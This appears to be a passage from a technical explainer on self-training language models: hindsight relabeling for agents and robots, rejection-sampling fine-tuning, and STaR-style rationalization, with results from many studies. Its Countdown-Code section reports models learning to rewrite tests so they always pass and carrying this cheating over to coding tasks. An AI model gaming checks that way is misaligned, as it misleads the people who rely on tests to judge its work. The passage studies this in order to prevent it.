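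ECHO doesn't change the model's weights. The agent still receives its real command each time, and directions to the star are only information it can use. A bad plan can mislead it, but someone can find the plan and delete it. Training on rewritten steps would remove this safeguard. Ding tested a version of ECHO that trains on them, and it scored 21.6% on the WebArena tasks, higher than training on successes only but lower than AgentHER.

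Kirtania, Biyani and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Language Agents through BREW*, deal with doubtful labels by running the agent again. A language model writes a new task that fits a failed attempt, and the agent then tries that task. About half of the failed attempts became successes this way. Because the agent acts under the new instruction, the new attempt isn't off-policy, and the agent doesn't have to learn from actions meant for a different task. The method requires another attempt, which takes much more effort with a robot than with a spreadsheet agent.

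### Learning from Hindsight on robots

Xu and colleagues' method, Learning from Hindsight, avoids the extra attempt and corrects for the mismatch mathematically. In simulation, the robot makes eight attempts at a command. If their average score is below 0.8, the program picks one failed attempt at random and gives the video, with a list of the objects in the scene, to a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and outputs text. The model writes an instruction for what the robot did, or "Nothing" if the robot never touched anything.

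The model then judges all eight attempts against that one instruction. An attempt scores 1 for success, 0 for failure and 0.5 if the model is unsure. The attempts need a shared instruction because GRPO learns by comparing each attempt with the rest of its group. The relabeled group adds a second, capped term to the training objective and leaves the original term unchanged.

The robot chose its actions under the old instruction g, so training under the new instruction g′ needs a correction. The exact correction multiplies the ratio π(action | situation, g′) / π(action | situation, g) over the current step and all earlier ones. This product becomes useless over a long attempt. For example, a ratio of 0.94 at every step gives a product of 0.002 after 100 steps. In Xu and colleagues' data, the median product was about two trillionths, and the largest tenth of the products made up 69% of the total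 weight. Training with the exact correction did worse than GRPO without any relabeling.

Learning from Hindsight therefore uses only the ratio for the current step, which had a median of 0.94. (Zhang, Yao and colleagues use the same kind of ratio for each token of text.) This introduces a bias, because the ratio accounts for how likely the robot is to close its gripper when it is above the tape, but not for how likely it is to be above the tape. The bias is small if the robot acts similarly under both instructions, as it probably did early in the physical experiment, when it often grasped the tape whatever the command. The bias should grow as the robot learns to tell the commands apart, but by then fewer groups fall below the threshold for relabeling.

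The physical robot first learned nine other tasks from 20 demonstrations each. It then practiced "put the green container in the bowl", with a person scoring the attempts. After 160 attempts, the robot succeeded 56% of the time with Learning from Hindsight and 22% with GRPO. Each method had only one training run, so some of this difference may be luck. In simulation, with four runs per method, Learning from Hindsight matched GRPO's final performance with about a fifth of the attempts.

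Xu and colleagues also removed parts of the labeling process, and each removal slowed learning. Without the option to answer "Nothing", the model turned attempts in which the robot only hovered into examples of success. Without "unsure", it had to give a definite score to unclear videos. Without the list of objects, its instructions became less consistent. Even with all three, some labels were wrong. In one published example, the robot failed to put a wine bottle in a bowl, and the model labeled the attempt with an instruction to pour the bottle's contents into the bowl.

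Other comparisons help explain the gain. Rephrasing the command, rescoring the attempts under the original command, and assigning random scores each did only slightly better than GRPO. Relabeling every group, including the mostly successful ones, did worse than relabeling only the groups below the threshold.

### A direct test for goal shift

The microwave experiment is the most direct test of whether relabeling changes what a robot pursues. The robot was told to "close the microwave" and had no successes at the start. With GRPO, its success rate stayed at zero because nearly every group contained only failures. Learning from Hindsight could use almost 80% of the groups by relabeling attempts so that the robot got credit for putting the mug in the microwave or opening the door.

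Under the command "close the microwave", success rose from 0% to 94% and mug-directed behavior fell to 0%, although these labels could easily have caused a goal shift. The mug was in the scene and the robot was earning rewards for moving it, so it could have come to prefer the mug and reached for it under this command. Another label rewarded the exact opposite of the command.

The two figures aren't independent, since a robot that closes the microwave 94% of the time has little opportunity to do anything else. The success rate is still informative, though, because the mug was available throughout. Partway through training, the robot trained without relabeling was still approaching the same mug repeatedly. The tendency to approach the mug was there from the start, and relabeling seems to have tied it to commands that mention the mug.

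The robot's 0% success after training with shuffled instructions supports this. In Ding's experiment, training with random requests still helped a little, but the model also had 500 real successes to learn from. The robot had none, so it depended entirely on what the relabeled examples taught it about doors and microwaves.

This is one simulated task with one tempting object. A broader test used eight instructions from tasks and scenes the robots hadn't trained on. Learning from Hindsight did better than GRPO on five, tied on two and did worse on one. These results don't suggest a general loss of instruction following, but eight are too few to rule out losses on particular instructions.

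Relabeled instructions worked much worse with pure imitation. Xu and colleagues adapted the 2023 method of Zhang and colleagues to the simulated robot, training it to copy each relabeled attempt and using the contrastive loss. After 20 training steps, the robot succeeded 1.5% of the time, compared with 22.8% with GRPO and 29.1% with Learning from Hindsight.

The experiment doesn't isolate the cause, but imitation lacks several of the protections in Learning from Hindsight. It copies clumsy movements as well as useful ones, and it is exposed to the averaging fault, in which actions common under other commands displace the right ones. It also has no term that rewards success at the original command. Learning from Hindsight scores all eight attempts against each new instruction, so its robot also learns from attempts that failed to put the mug in the microwave, while the imitating robot trains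 only on attempts labeled as successes.

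## Rejection-sampling fine-tuning: what the filter selects

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is also a form of imitation, but it avoids the mismatch between instruction and behavior. The model copies only answers sampled for the same problem, so no example pairs an instruction with an attempt at something else. What changes is the mix of examples, because a check decides which answers the model trains on. The loop has five steps:

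1. Sample n answers to each problem from the current model.
2. Check each answer, for example by comparing its final number with the known one.
3. Discard the answers that fail.
4. Fine-tune the model to make the remaining answers more likely.
5. Start again with the new model.

Several versions of this loop appeared around 2023. In RFT, Yuan and colleagues sampled solutions from models they had already fine-tuned and added the correct ones to the training data. In RAFT, Dong and colleagues kept the highest-scoring answers and repeated the process. ReST, from Gulcehre and colleagues, alternated between sampling and offline reinforcement learning on the samples. In ReST-EM, Singh and colleagues simplified ReST to a yes-or-no filter followed by fine-tuning. STaR uses a similar loop but adds explanations written with the answer in view.

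*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes rejection-sampling fine-tuning as widely used but poorly documented, with WebGPT and Llama 2 Chat among the early users. Both filtered answers with a reward model, a network trained to score them. The method is still used alongside reinforcement learning. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a report on a vision-language model for physical-world agents, describes using it between two rounds of reinforcement learning. The model from the first round produces four reasoning traces per question, and a fresh copy is trained on those that pass the filter before the second round.

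### What each update follows

For one problem x, let p be the probability that the model's answer passes the check. Fine-tuning on an answer y moves the model's weights along ∇ log π(y | x), the direction that raises the log-probability of that answer fastest. Answers that fail contribute nothing, so the average contribution of one sample is

E[pass(y) · ∇ log π(y | x)] = Σ π(y | x) · ∇ log π(y | x) = Σ ∇π(y | x) = ∇p

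Here pass(y) is 1 if the answer y passes the check and 0 otherwise, and the sums run over the passing answers. If the trainer keeps every passing answer among n samples, the expected update is n∇p. The average of this update over problems drawn from P points in the direction that raises J fastest, if passing the check means doing the task.

Some versions give each problem equal weight by averaging over its correct answers. The expected update then becomes

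E[∇ log π(y | x) | y passes] = ∇p / p = ∇ log p

Davis and Recht (2025) derive this identity in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* and also treat the practical case where the trainer skips any problem without a correct sample. Skipping multiplies the update by 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance that at least one sample is correct. *ANCORA* (2026) also gives this factor. Keeping one correct answer at random gives the same expected update, with more noise.

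Suppose the model passes one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and we sample n = 4 answers to each. Keeping every correct answer yields an average of 3.6 examples of the easy problem and 0.4 of the hard one. Keeping at most one correct answer per problem yields averages of 0.9999 and 0.34. This reduces the ratio from nine to about three, but the easy problem still supplies most of the data.

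At the first training step, these counts exaggerate the difference, because another example of an easy problem mostly repeats what the model already does. If each pass rate p is a logistic function of a single parameter, and the trainer keeps every correct sample, the first update to that parameter is proportional to p(1 − p). This is 0.09 for both problems, and 0.0099 for a problem with a pass rate of 1%.

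The next table shows the weight each rule gives ∇p. Only comparisons within a row matter, because changing the learning rate rescales the whole row.

| Rule | p = 0.9 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every correct answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Keep at most one of four samples | 1.1 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| Follow log p exactly | 1.1 | 10 | 100 |
| GRPO, with many samples | 3.3 | 3.3 | 10 |

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the second row approaches the third as n grows, so extra samples change the objective as well as reducing noise. Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer any of these objectives to p itself. A model flexible enough to solve every problem would maximize all of them, but when capacity or training time is limited, as is usual, training on different objectives produces different models.

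The identities also hold only while the samples come from the current model. Trainers often make several passes over a fixed set of answers, and the model then learns to imitate that set. If they kept every correct answer, each problem's share of the set is proportional to the number of answers sampled for it times its pass rate, which causes the tilt toward easy problems. The examples are all correct, but a model that can't fit them all will fit the common ones best.

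Imitating a fixed set still has some connection to the intended objective. Because u ≥ 1 + log u for any positive u,

new p ≥ old p + E[pass(y) · log(π_new(y | x) / π_old(y | x))]

with y sampled from the old model. Fine-tuning raises the right-hand side. The two sides are equal when the models are the same, and *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) notes that a bound of this kind becomes looser as the trained model moves away from the one that supplied the data. Rejection sampling therefore keeps the intended objective when the check is accurate, hard problems still produce examples, and the trainer draws new samples before the model has moved far.

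### Hard problems drop out

In *DART-Math*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured the bias toward easier problems in MetaMathQA, a popular dataset of model-written math solutions. The dataset contained no new solutions for 51.1% of the hardest training problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems. The hardest problems were the largest group in the original collection but received only 10.5% of the solutions.

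Their remedy samples hard problems more often. One version tries to collect 40 correct solutions to every problem. Another makes the number of correct solutions proportional to the problem's failure rate, up to 192 for the hardest. They compared both with ordinary rejection sampling, using about 590,000 examples for each method. A separate math model, DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, wrote all the solutions. The table shows average accuracy on six math benchmarks.

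| Model trained | Ordinary sampling | Equal numbers | More for hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 34.3% | 37.4% | 38.8% |
| Llama3-8B | 35.2% | 38.7% | 39.7% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 48.3% | 49.2% | 49.4% |
| Llama3-70B | 48.5% | 49.1% | 49.3% |

The correction improved the weaker models by about four points and the stronger ones by about one. When hard problems received more solutions, Llama3-8B's score rose from 39.7% to 46.6% on the MATH test but fell from 81.7% to 81.1% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. Choosing the weights therefore partly means choosing P, and someone who mainly wanted help with grade-school arithmetic would have no reason to make this correction.

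It also takes a lot of compute. Tong and colleagues used 160 GPU-days to draw about 150 million samples. A fix that needs less compute, guaranteeing one correct solution to every hard problem, didn't help much on MATH.

The imbalance persists when the loop repeats. In *AdaSTaR*, Koh, Oh and colleagues (2025) counted how often each science question entered training over ten rounds. Hard questions entered once or twice and easy ones 10 to 13 times. Across six datasets, 72.4% of the problems in the least-used quarter and 91.2% of those in the most-used quarter were still in the same quarter three rounds later. Their method prioritizes problems it hasn't sampled recently, starting with those the model solves least often, and includes more easy ones while the model is weak. It had the best accuracy on all six benchmarks and used 58.6% less computation on average than the most accurate alternative.

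Other methods set the number of samples for each problem according to its pass rate. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) does this because a problem with few accepted answers produces noisy updates. But the pass rate is hard to estimate. Four samples of a hard problem often include no accepted answer, and the program may drop the problem if it estimates a pass rate of zero. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) therefore estimates pass rates from earlier passes through the data or with another model.

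Selecting problems by difficulty has had less effect than changing the number of solutions per problem. In *HS-STaR* (2025), training only on problems at the boundary of the model's ability was just 0.2% better than training on all problems. In *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026), accuracy was 69.6% with the full set and 66.9% without the problems that the model always or never solved. Chaudhry had predicted before training that removing them would help. The remaining problems still contributed examples according to their pass rates, in the same proportions as before.

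### Old samples and fresh ones

Chaudhry mainly compared rejection sampling with GRPO, the policy-gradient method described earlier. The task was to solve small counting problems, such as filtering a range of integers and adding up what remains. Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, trained on at most 100 problems. Rejection sampling drew 192 answers to each problem from the model before training, while GRPO drew new answers from the current model at each of its 300 steps.

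After training on the mixed set of easy, medium and hard problems, the model solved 69.6% of new problems with rejection sampling and 78.8% with GRPO, compared with 67.3% before training. The difference was concentrated on hard problems, where the untrained model solved 29.0%, the versions trained by rejection sampling 23.3% to 29.7%, and those trained with GRPO 40.7% to 58.0%. Hard problems made up 34 of the 100 problems in the mixed set but only 595 (7.5%) of the 7,961 answers the filter kept.

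Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, found a much smaller gap. They sampled from the current model throughout training and had a pool of about 860,000 math problems. The table shows average accuracy on three math benchmarks. RAFT++ is RAFT with a correction for answers from a slightly older version of the model.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
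|---|---|---|
| No training | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

Fresh sampling probably explains part of the difference between the two studies. Chaudhry repeated rejection sampling for three rounds, each starting from the latest model, and this closed 3.2 points of GRPO's 10.9-point lead on the selected problems. But those rounds also involved more training steps, and running the same model on a different machine could change a score by up to 2.3 points.

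GRPO also learns from failed answers, but using more of them isn't always better. Xiong and colleagues found that including problems with only wrong answers considerably harmed plain policy-gradient training. Most of GRPO's advantage over that method came from ignoring these problems, which rejection sampling does automatically.

*Beyond English-Centric Training* (2025) provides a third comparison, in which the filtered answers came from a model that had already been through reinforcement learning. Training on them still did worse than GRPO in every language tested. Good examples from another model evidently weren't a substitute for training the model on its own attempts.

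### When the check passes the wrong answers

An inaccurate check can change what the model learns to do. Suppose 5% of a model's answers solve a programming problem correctly, another 5% pass by exploiting a flaw in the tests, and the remaining 90% fail. The filter keeps only the answers that pass, so exploits rise from 5% of the answers to 50% of the kept data.

If h is the share of honest solutions among all answers and e is the share of successful exploits, exploits make up e / (h + e) of the kept data, no matter how many samples are drawn. With e = 5%, this is about 5% on an easy problem where h is 90%, but 91% on a hard one where h is 0.5%. If the hard problem is sampled until 40 answers pass, about 36 of them will be exploits. Correcting the tilt toward easy problems by collecting more answers to hard ones therefore makes an accurate check more important.

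Koh and colleagues saw a milder version of this. They used GPT-4o to look for flawed reasoning behind correct final answers, and found 9% more of it when the program favored hard problems without mixing in easier ones. Their method therefore includes easy problems early on.

In the programming example, exact imitation of the kept answers would raise both honest solutions and exploits from 5% to 50%, so J would improve tenfold. A second round on the same problem would change nothing, because every answer now passes. New problems are likely to favor the exploit, since it may work on all of them, while each honest solution takes new work.

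Checks with few possible outcomes are especially easy to pass by luck. In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) trained a model to explain which of two responses had the higher rating in UltraFeedback, a large dataset of AI-rated responses. Random guessing would pick the right response half the time. Fine-tuning only on the explanations that led to the right choice left accuracy at 67.4%, about the same as before. Accuracy rose to 73.9% with DPO, a preference-training method that also used the explanations that led to the wrong choice. The experiment doesn't show how much lucky guesses contributed to these results.

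Developers can add checks on the reasoning. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* uses a language model to reject incoherent or shortcut reasoning, and prefers questions on which the four samples agree. This preference helps filter out lucky guesses, but it also favors easy questions and would miss an exploit that all four samples used.

### Countdown-Code

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a few exploits get through the filter. Their task is a number game in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, using each exactly once. The model receives two Python files, one with the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and the other with the test. It returns edited versions of both, so it can solve the puzzle, change the target or rewrite the test to accept anything.

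This setup allows two exact measurements. The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes, and the true reward is 1 if the answer solves the original puzzle. An attempt that earns the proxy reward without the true one counts as reward hacking.

The researchers collected about 16,000 solutions from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, were hacks. Nobody had asked o4-mini to hack, but it sometimes rewrote the test when it couldn't find a solution. This was distillation rather than self-training, because the examples came from another model, but it used the ordinary rejection-sampling filter.

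The researchers then trained eight smaller models using reinforcement learning with GRPO, rewarding them for passing the test and for correct formatting. Without prior fine-tuning on the filtered solutions, only two of the eight learned to hack. The researchers then fine-tuned the other six on those solutions before reinforcement learning. Hacking was still close to zero at the start of reinforcement learning, so a check at that point would have found little wrong. Within about 100 steps, it was rising in most of these models. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, it peaked at 80–90% during training and exceeded 96% in the final evaluation. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

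So few examples can matter because their share can grow with each round of training. Suppose a model either attempts a puzzle honestly or rewrites the test, that honest attempts succeed half the time, and that rewriting always works. If each round trains the model to imitate the passing attempts exactly, the odds of rewriting double each time. If rewriting starts at 1% of attempts, it reaches 56% after seven rounds. GRPO works differently, but it also reinforces whatever passes more often. Neither method would reinforce rewriting in a model that never did it.

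The kind of hack also suggests that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned to hack from its fine-tuning data, which consisted of o4-mini's solutions. In nearly all of its hacks, it made the test always return "True". Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone, instead changed the target to 175 when it couldn't reach the given target of 57.

Khalifa and colleagues tested the effect of the proportion of hacks by training three small models on sets of 2,000 examples that contained 5%, 10% or 20% hacks. Larger proportions generally led to earlier hacking. Llama-3.2-3B reached a hacking rate of about 80% at all three proportions. Qwen2.5-3B leveled off at about 19% with 5% hacks, compared with 45–52% at the higher proportions.

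The cheating carried over to ordinary programming problems. On HumanEval, a standard set of short coding tasks, the models saw up to three test cases while others stayed hidden. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. A language model judged which solutions cheated, and it agreed moderately to substantially with human raters. The method of cheating was new. When asked for the largest proper divisor of a number, one model's solution always returned 1 because that was the answer in both visible tests. On a harder set of problems, the cheating rates were 10–14%.

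Removing the hacks before fine-tuning kept Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's hacking rate near zero throughout the same reinforcement learning, even though the model could still edit the test. It solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly. Since the model could evidently learn to solve most of them, its 96% hacking rate after training on the unfiltered data looks like a goal shift. Although told to solve the puzzle, it came to work toward a passing test, and it solved fewer puzzles honestly as hacking spread.

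Other remedies were less complete. Reducing the reward for hacks kept them below 20% and let honest performance recover. A prompt that forbade editing the test also suppressed hacking, but its stricter wording reduced honest success to zero.

The clean filter needs an exact check of every example, but only once, before training. Few real tasks allow an exact check. For coding agents, a program can at least detect changes to the test files or make those files read-only. Even a perfect filter can leave unwanted tendencies in the reasoning behind honest answers, as the coding experiment by Azarbal and colleagues showed.

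### Narrowing over repeated rounds

Repeated training on correct answers can make a model both more reliable and less varied. Researchers measure this by comparing pass@1, the chance that a single answer is correct, with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. All of Chaudhry's main training runs raised the average accuracy of sampled answers, but none raised pass@64. The untrained model solved 98.0% of the test problems in 64 attempts, while the GRPO versions solved 95.7% to 96.7%, a difference that could be due to chance.

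Xiong and colleagues observed the narrowing during training. The entropy of the model's output, a measure of its variety, fell much faster with RAFT++ than with GRPO. The model trained with RAFT++ improved faster at first, then slowed after about 100 rounds and ended slightly behind the one trained with GRPO. The researchers suggest it had stopped producing different lines of reasoning to learn from. A change to RAFT++ that kept entropy higher also improved its later results.

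In theory, an exact yes-or-no filter removes the wrong answers and leaves the proportions among the correct ones unchanged. The model still loses variety because it trains on a limited number of samples. Suppose 90% of the correct answers to a problem use algebra, 10% use a diagram, and the trainer keeps four per round. About two times in three, none of the four uses a diagram, and a model that fits them exactly will never use a diagram again. Over many such runs, the average share of diagrams stays at 10%, but the chance that two answers from the same model use different methods falls by a quarter each round, from 18% at the start to about 4% after five rounds. If the trainer kept 192 answers per round, that chance would fall by only 0.5% each round.

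The update itself can add to this. *Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (2025) models reasoning as a series of steps and proves a "squeezing effect" for RAFT. Its bound implies, for example, that a step the model takes 90% of the time gains more from an update than an alternative it takes 1% of the time.

A graded score narrows the output even with unlimited samples. If an answer's chance of staying in the data is proportional to its score, k rounds of exact imitation multiply its share by its score to the power k, before shares are rescaled to sum to 1. If two styles start out equally common and score 1.0 and 0.9, the lower-scoring style is only 12% as common as the other after 20 rounds. When the score reflects what the designers want, this is the intended improvement, with some loss of variety. But if the reward model scores answers higher just for being longer, the trained model shifts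 toward longer answers.

Narrowing is avoidable. The method in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* gives more weight to problems with low pass rates and samples from the current model throughout training. In training on about 50,000 math problems, it improved pass@k over both the untrained model and GRPO in seven of eight comparisons. The method also uses failed answers to reduce noise, so the improvement may not come entirely from the weighting.

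Losing variety doesn't by itself lower J, which depends only on whether each answer succeeds. A narrowed model still solves the task, but in fewer ways. A trainer has to score the answers by the true standard to distinguish this narrowing from goal shift. In Countdown-Code, the proxy score rose while the true score fell, which narrowing among correct solutions can't explain.

The two can occur together, and then the shift is harder to undo. After reinforcement learning, 85% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers were hacks when it sampled with ordinary randomness, so at most 15% were honest solutions. Nearly all the hacks used the same edit. If a trainer then repaired the check and drew four answers per puzzle, at most 48% of the puzzles would yield an honest example to train on.

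## STaR: training on explanations written after seeing the answer

A filter that keeps only correct answers yields no training examples from problems the model never solves. Drawing more samples helps, but it takes more computation and lets in more lucky guesses. In STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), Zelikman and colleagues showed the model the correct answer to each problem it had failed and had it write an explanation that led to that answer.

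One round has five steps:

1. The model attempts every problem, writing an explanation and then an answer. A few worked examples in the prompt show it the format.
2. A program keeps the attempts that end in the correct answer.
3. For each failed problem, the program adds the correct answer to the prompt as a hint, and the model writes a new explanation.
4. The program keeps the new explanations that end in the correct answer and removes the hint from their prompts.
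5. The trainer fine-tunes the original pretrained model on both sets. The resulting model makes the attempts in the next round.

Steps 3 and 4 are the rationalization. Without them, STaR is a rejection-sampling loop with one answer per problem. STaR restarts training from the original model in each iteration to limit overfitting.

Worked examples in the prompt also show the model how to use a hint. One asks where you put your grapes just before checking out, with the word "CORRECT" next to the option "grocery cart". The sample explanation is that the answer should be a place where groceries go before checkout. The model writes explanations in the same style for the problems it got wrong, then trains on them with the mark removed from the questions.

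Unlike hindsight relabeling, STaR keeps the task the designers wanted, and every training example has the right answer. But an explanation written after seeing the answer may depend on information the model won't have when it faces a new question.

### The 2022 results

Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model. Its scores are very low by today's standards, so only the differences between columns still matter.

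| Test | Fine-tuned to answer directly | STaR without rationalization | STaR with rationalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 60.0% | 68.8% | 72.5% |
| GSM8K | 5.8% | 10.1% | 10.7% |

CommonsenseQA consists of five-option questions about everyday situations. Rationalization supplied explanations for an extra 8.5% of its training questions and brought GPT-J close to the 73.0% scored by a fine-tuned GPT-3, a model 30 times larger. On the grade-school math problems of GSM8K, rationalization supplied explanations for only 0.5% of the training set, or about 37 problems. The version with rationalization scored 0.6 points higher than the version without it, but it also ran for ten more rounds, so the difference is hardly evidence about rationalization.

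The third task was adding two numbers of up to five digits, with each carry written out. STaR reached 89.5% after 16 rounds, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on sums without the steps. There is no matching final figure for STaR without rationalization. With rationalization, accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% after one round, and the model learned several lengths at once. Without it, the model generally had to become good at one length before improving on the next.

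A correct answer sometimes came with a useless explanation. For example, one question describes a squirrel running up to its home and asks where a small dog is likely to be barking. The model's explanation was "Squirrels are not small dogs. Therefore, the answer is tree". Twenty crowdworkers tended to prefer STaR's explanations to the untrained model's, but the version of STaR they ranked was trained without rationalization.

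### What a correct answer reveals about the explanation

Zelikman and colleagues warned that tasks with high chance accuracy, such as yes-or-no decisions, produce many poor explanations that pass the filter. They left open how to remove these explanations.

Suppose 20% of a model's explanations are sound and always lead to the right answer, and the rest end in a guess among m options. The sound share of the kept data is then

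0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8/m)

This is 33% for two options and 56% for five. If the answer is a number with a thousand plausible values, it is 99.6%.

If the model imitated the kept explanations exactly, the odds of a sound explanation would multiply by m each round, and 67% of the training data would be sound after three rounds even for yes-or-no questions. This estimate is optimistic because guessing, like an exploit, carries over to new problems more easily than sound reasoning does.

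With the answer in the prompt, nearly every explanation passes the answer check, so passing hardly changes the odds that an explanation is sound. Suppose a model answers 36 of 100 five-option problems correctly on its first attempts, 20 of them with sound explanations, and then rationalizes the other 64. If a fifth of those rationalizations are sound, the same share as in the 100 first attempts, the sound share of the whole dataset falls from 56% to 33%. Rationalization raises the sound share only if more than 56% of the hinted explanations are sound.

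Explanations written after seeing the answer might be sound, because knowing the conclusion of an argument can make the argument easier to find. The task also matters. In the addition experiment, a mistake in the written steps usually led to a wrong sum, though less reliably when the model had seen the sum in advance.

Poesia, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) tested a stricter filter in *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models*. Their tool, LogicGuide, connects a language model to a theorem prover. The model first translates a puzzle's assumptions into formal statements. When it marks a later step as an inference, the tool allows only conclusions that follow from those statements. The model can still stop using the tool and guess.

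They ran two rounds of STaR, without rationalization, on LLaMA 13B. The puzzles were true-or-false questions about rules such as "every wumpus is feisty". Training on all the correct answers that the model wrote without the tool gave no meaningful improvement. Mahan and colleagues got a similar result when their model chose between two responses. Training on all the correct answers written with the tool raised accuracy from 72% to 80% after one round, and training only on those with certified reasoning raised it to as much as 86%.

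The last two versions both used the tool, so the difference between them comes from the filter. The stricter filter removed some correct answers that the model had guessed after a few valid steps.

The benefit also carried over to questions that are hard to formalize. Poesia and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 120 of its own correct solutions to logic puzzles, then tested it without the tool on ReClor, a set of reasoning questions from standardized exams. It scored 52.5% before training, 58.3% after training on ordinary solutions and 65% after training on solutions written with the tool. Ordinary correct solutions helped somewhat here, perhaps because the model was stronger.

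### The explanation as a hidden variable

Outside formal logic, a trainer rarely has a certificate. Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, treat the explanation as something nobody observed and average over the possibilities. Let x be the question, y the correct answer and z an explanation. The model's probability of answering correctly is

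p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) · p(y | z, x)

where the sum runs over all explanations. If the explanation settles the answer, the identity for filtered answers applies, and the ideal training examples are draws from p(z | x, y). These are the explanations the model would have written *without* the answer, restricted to those that reach it. Rejection sampling produces them, but very slowly on hard problems.

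Rationalization samples from a different distribution, q(z | x, y), over the explanations the model writes when it can see the answer. Zelikman and colleagues suggested viewing q as a proposal distribution, meaning a convenient source of samples for estimating something about another distribution. An unbiased estimate would then weight each correct sample by p(z | x) / q(z | x, y), but STaR weights them all equally.

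The effect can be large. In this invented example, both kinds of explanation end in the correct answer:

| Explanation | Chance without the hint | Chance with the hint | Correct weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derives the answer | 2% | 20% | 0.1 |
| Merely asserts it | 1% | 80% | 0.0125 |

Rationalization is attractive because the hint makes derivations ten times as common, but it also makes bare assertions 80 times as common. Using equal weights instead of the correct ones reduces derivations' share of the training signal from two-thirds to one-fifth, with assertions making up the rest.

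The weights are unreliable for long texts because each one is a product over hundreds of tokens. Phan and colleagues tried a method that uses such weights and also trains the hinted model. Short explanations tended to get higher weights, so the explanations sometimes shrank until they were empty.

Careful tuning sometimes prevented this, but then the hinted model learned to write almost the same explanation it would have written without the hint, including the mistakes, and then give the correct answer anyway. In one run, the hint changed the distribution of the explanation by 0.61 nats (a unit of information) and that of the final answer by 42.5 nats. This model was specially trained, so STaR's simple hint may not have the same effect. But a filter that checks only the final answer would accept all of these explanations.

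Phan and colleagues' own method, TRICE, stores one explanation for each question, written with a hint if necessary. The model then keeps attempting the questions without hints, and each new correct explanation replaces the stored one. A hinted explanation therefore stays in use only until the model solves that question unaided.

| Method | 27 BIG-Bench Hard tasks | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| STaR | 62.0% | 53.5% |
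| Rejection sampling without hints | 64.6% | 77.9% |
| TRICE | 72.8% | 74.7% |

These figures come from PaLM 2-M, a mid-sized Google model, and training changed only a learned prompt. STaR did worst on both tests, but the hints may not be the cause, because the model also trained for many steps on one fixed set of explanations and largely memorized them. Phan and colleagues scored the answers but did not formally assess the reasoning.

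### Hints that leave out the answer

Recent methods still use the answer to train on hard problems. *RAVR* (2025) describes an experiment that gave Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, 50 questions it had failed eight times each, this time with the answer in the prompt, and asked it to derive the reasoning. RAVR uses such reasoning as a stand-in for what the model should write when it sees only the question. *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025) warns that sampling only when the model can see the answer can leave parts of its unaided behavior poorly trained.

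A trainer can also show the model only part of a solution. *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (2026) gives the model the first 80% of a human-written solution, which usually leaves out the answer. The model must finish the argument itself, so a correct answer is again some evidence that the reasoning works.

In a test on 4,428 competition problems with 64 attempts at each, the model solved 68.6% without help and 70.8% with the partial solution. It solved 5.9% of the problems only with the partial solution and 3.6% only without it. The method therefore trains on correct solutions from both kinds of attempt.

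### A teacher that has seen the answer

STaR trains a model on text it wrote with the hint. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) introduced on-policy self-distillation, in which the model writes without the hint and a second copy uses the hint to correct the text token by token.

The first copy, the student, sees only the problem and writes an attempt. The second copy, the teacher, sees the problem and a reference solution. The teacher writes nothing. At each position in the student's text, it gives a probability for every possible next token, and training moves the student's probabilities toward these. The loss is the average over positions of

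KL( p(· | x, s, text so far) ‖ p(· | x, text so far) )

where s is the solution and KL measures how far apart the two distributions are. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, explain that the original version keeps the teacher's weights fixed and limits how much any single token can add to the loss.

The extra information can also come from the student's attempt. In SDPO, the method in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), the teacher sees feedback such as the error message from a program the student wrote. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) treats both approaches as forms of one method, in which the teacher's context may come before or after the attempt.

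Because the student learns from its own text, it gets corrections in the situations its own mistakes lead to. In the SDPO experiments, training on the teacher's text, as STaR does, worked substantially worse.

But the teacher still has information that the student doesn't. Suppose the student has made an error and written "so the total is". A teacher given the solution puts nearly all its probability on "12". The student can easily copy that certainty because it is much the same on every problem, but it has to learn to work out the number, which differs from problem to problem.

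Robert and Qader describe a related effect, in which the training signal favors tokens that the solution makes more likely, such as connecting words and checkable facts. It discourages words that express hesitation, such as "wait" and "maybe", because a model is less likely to produce them when it has the answer.

### Does the student learn the answers?

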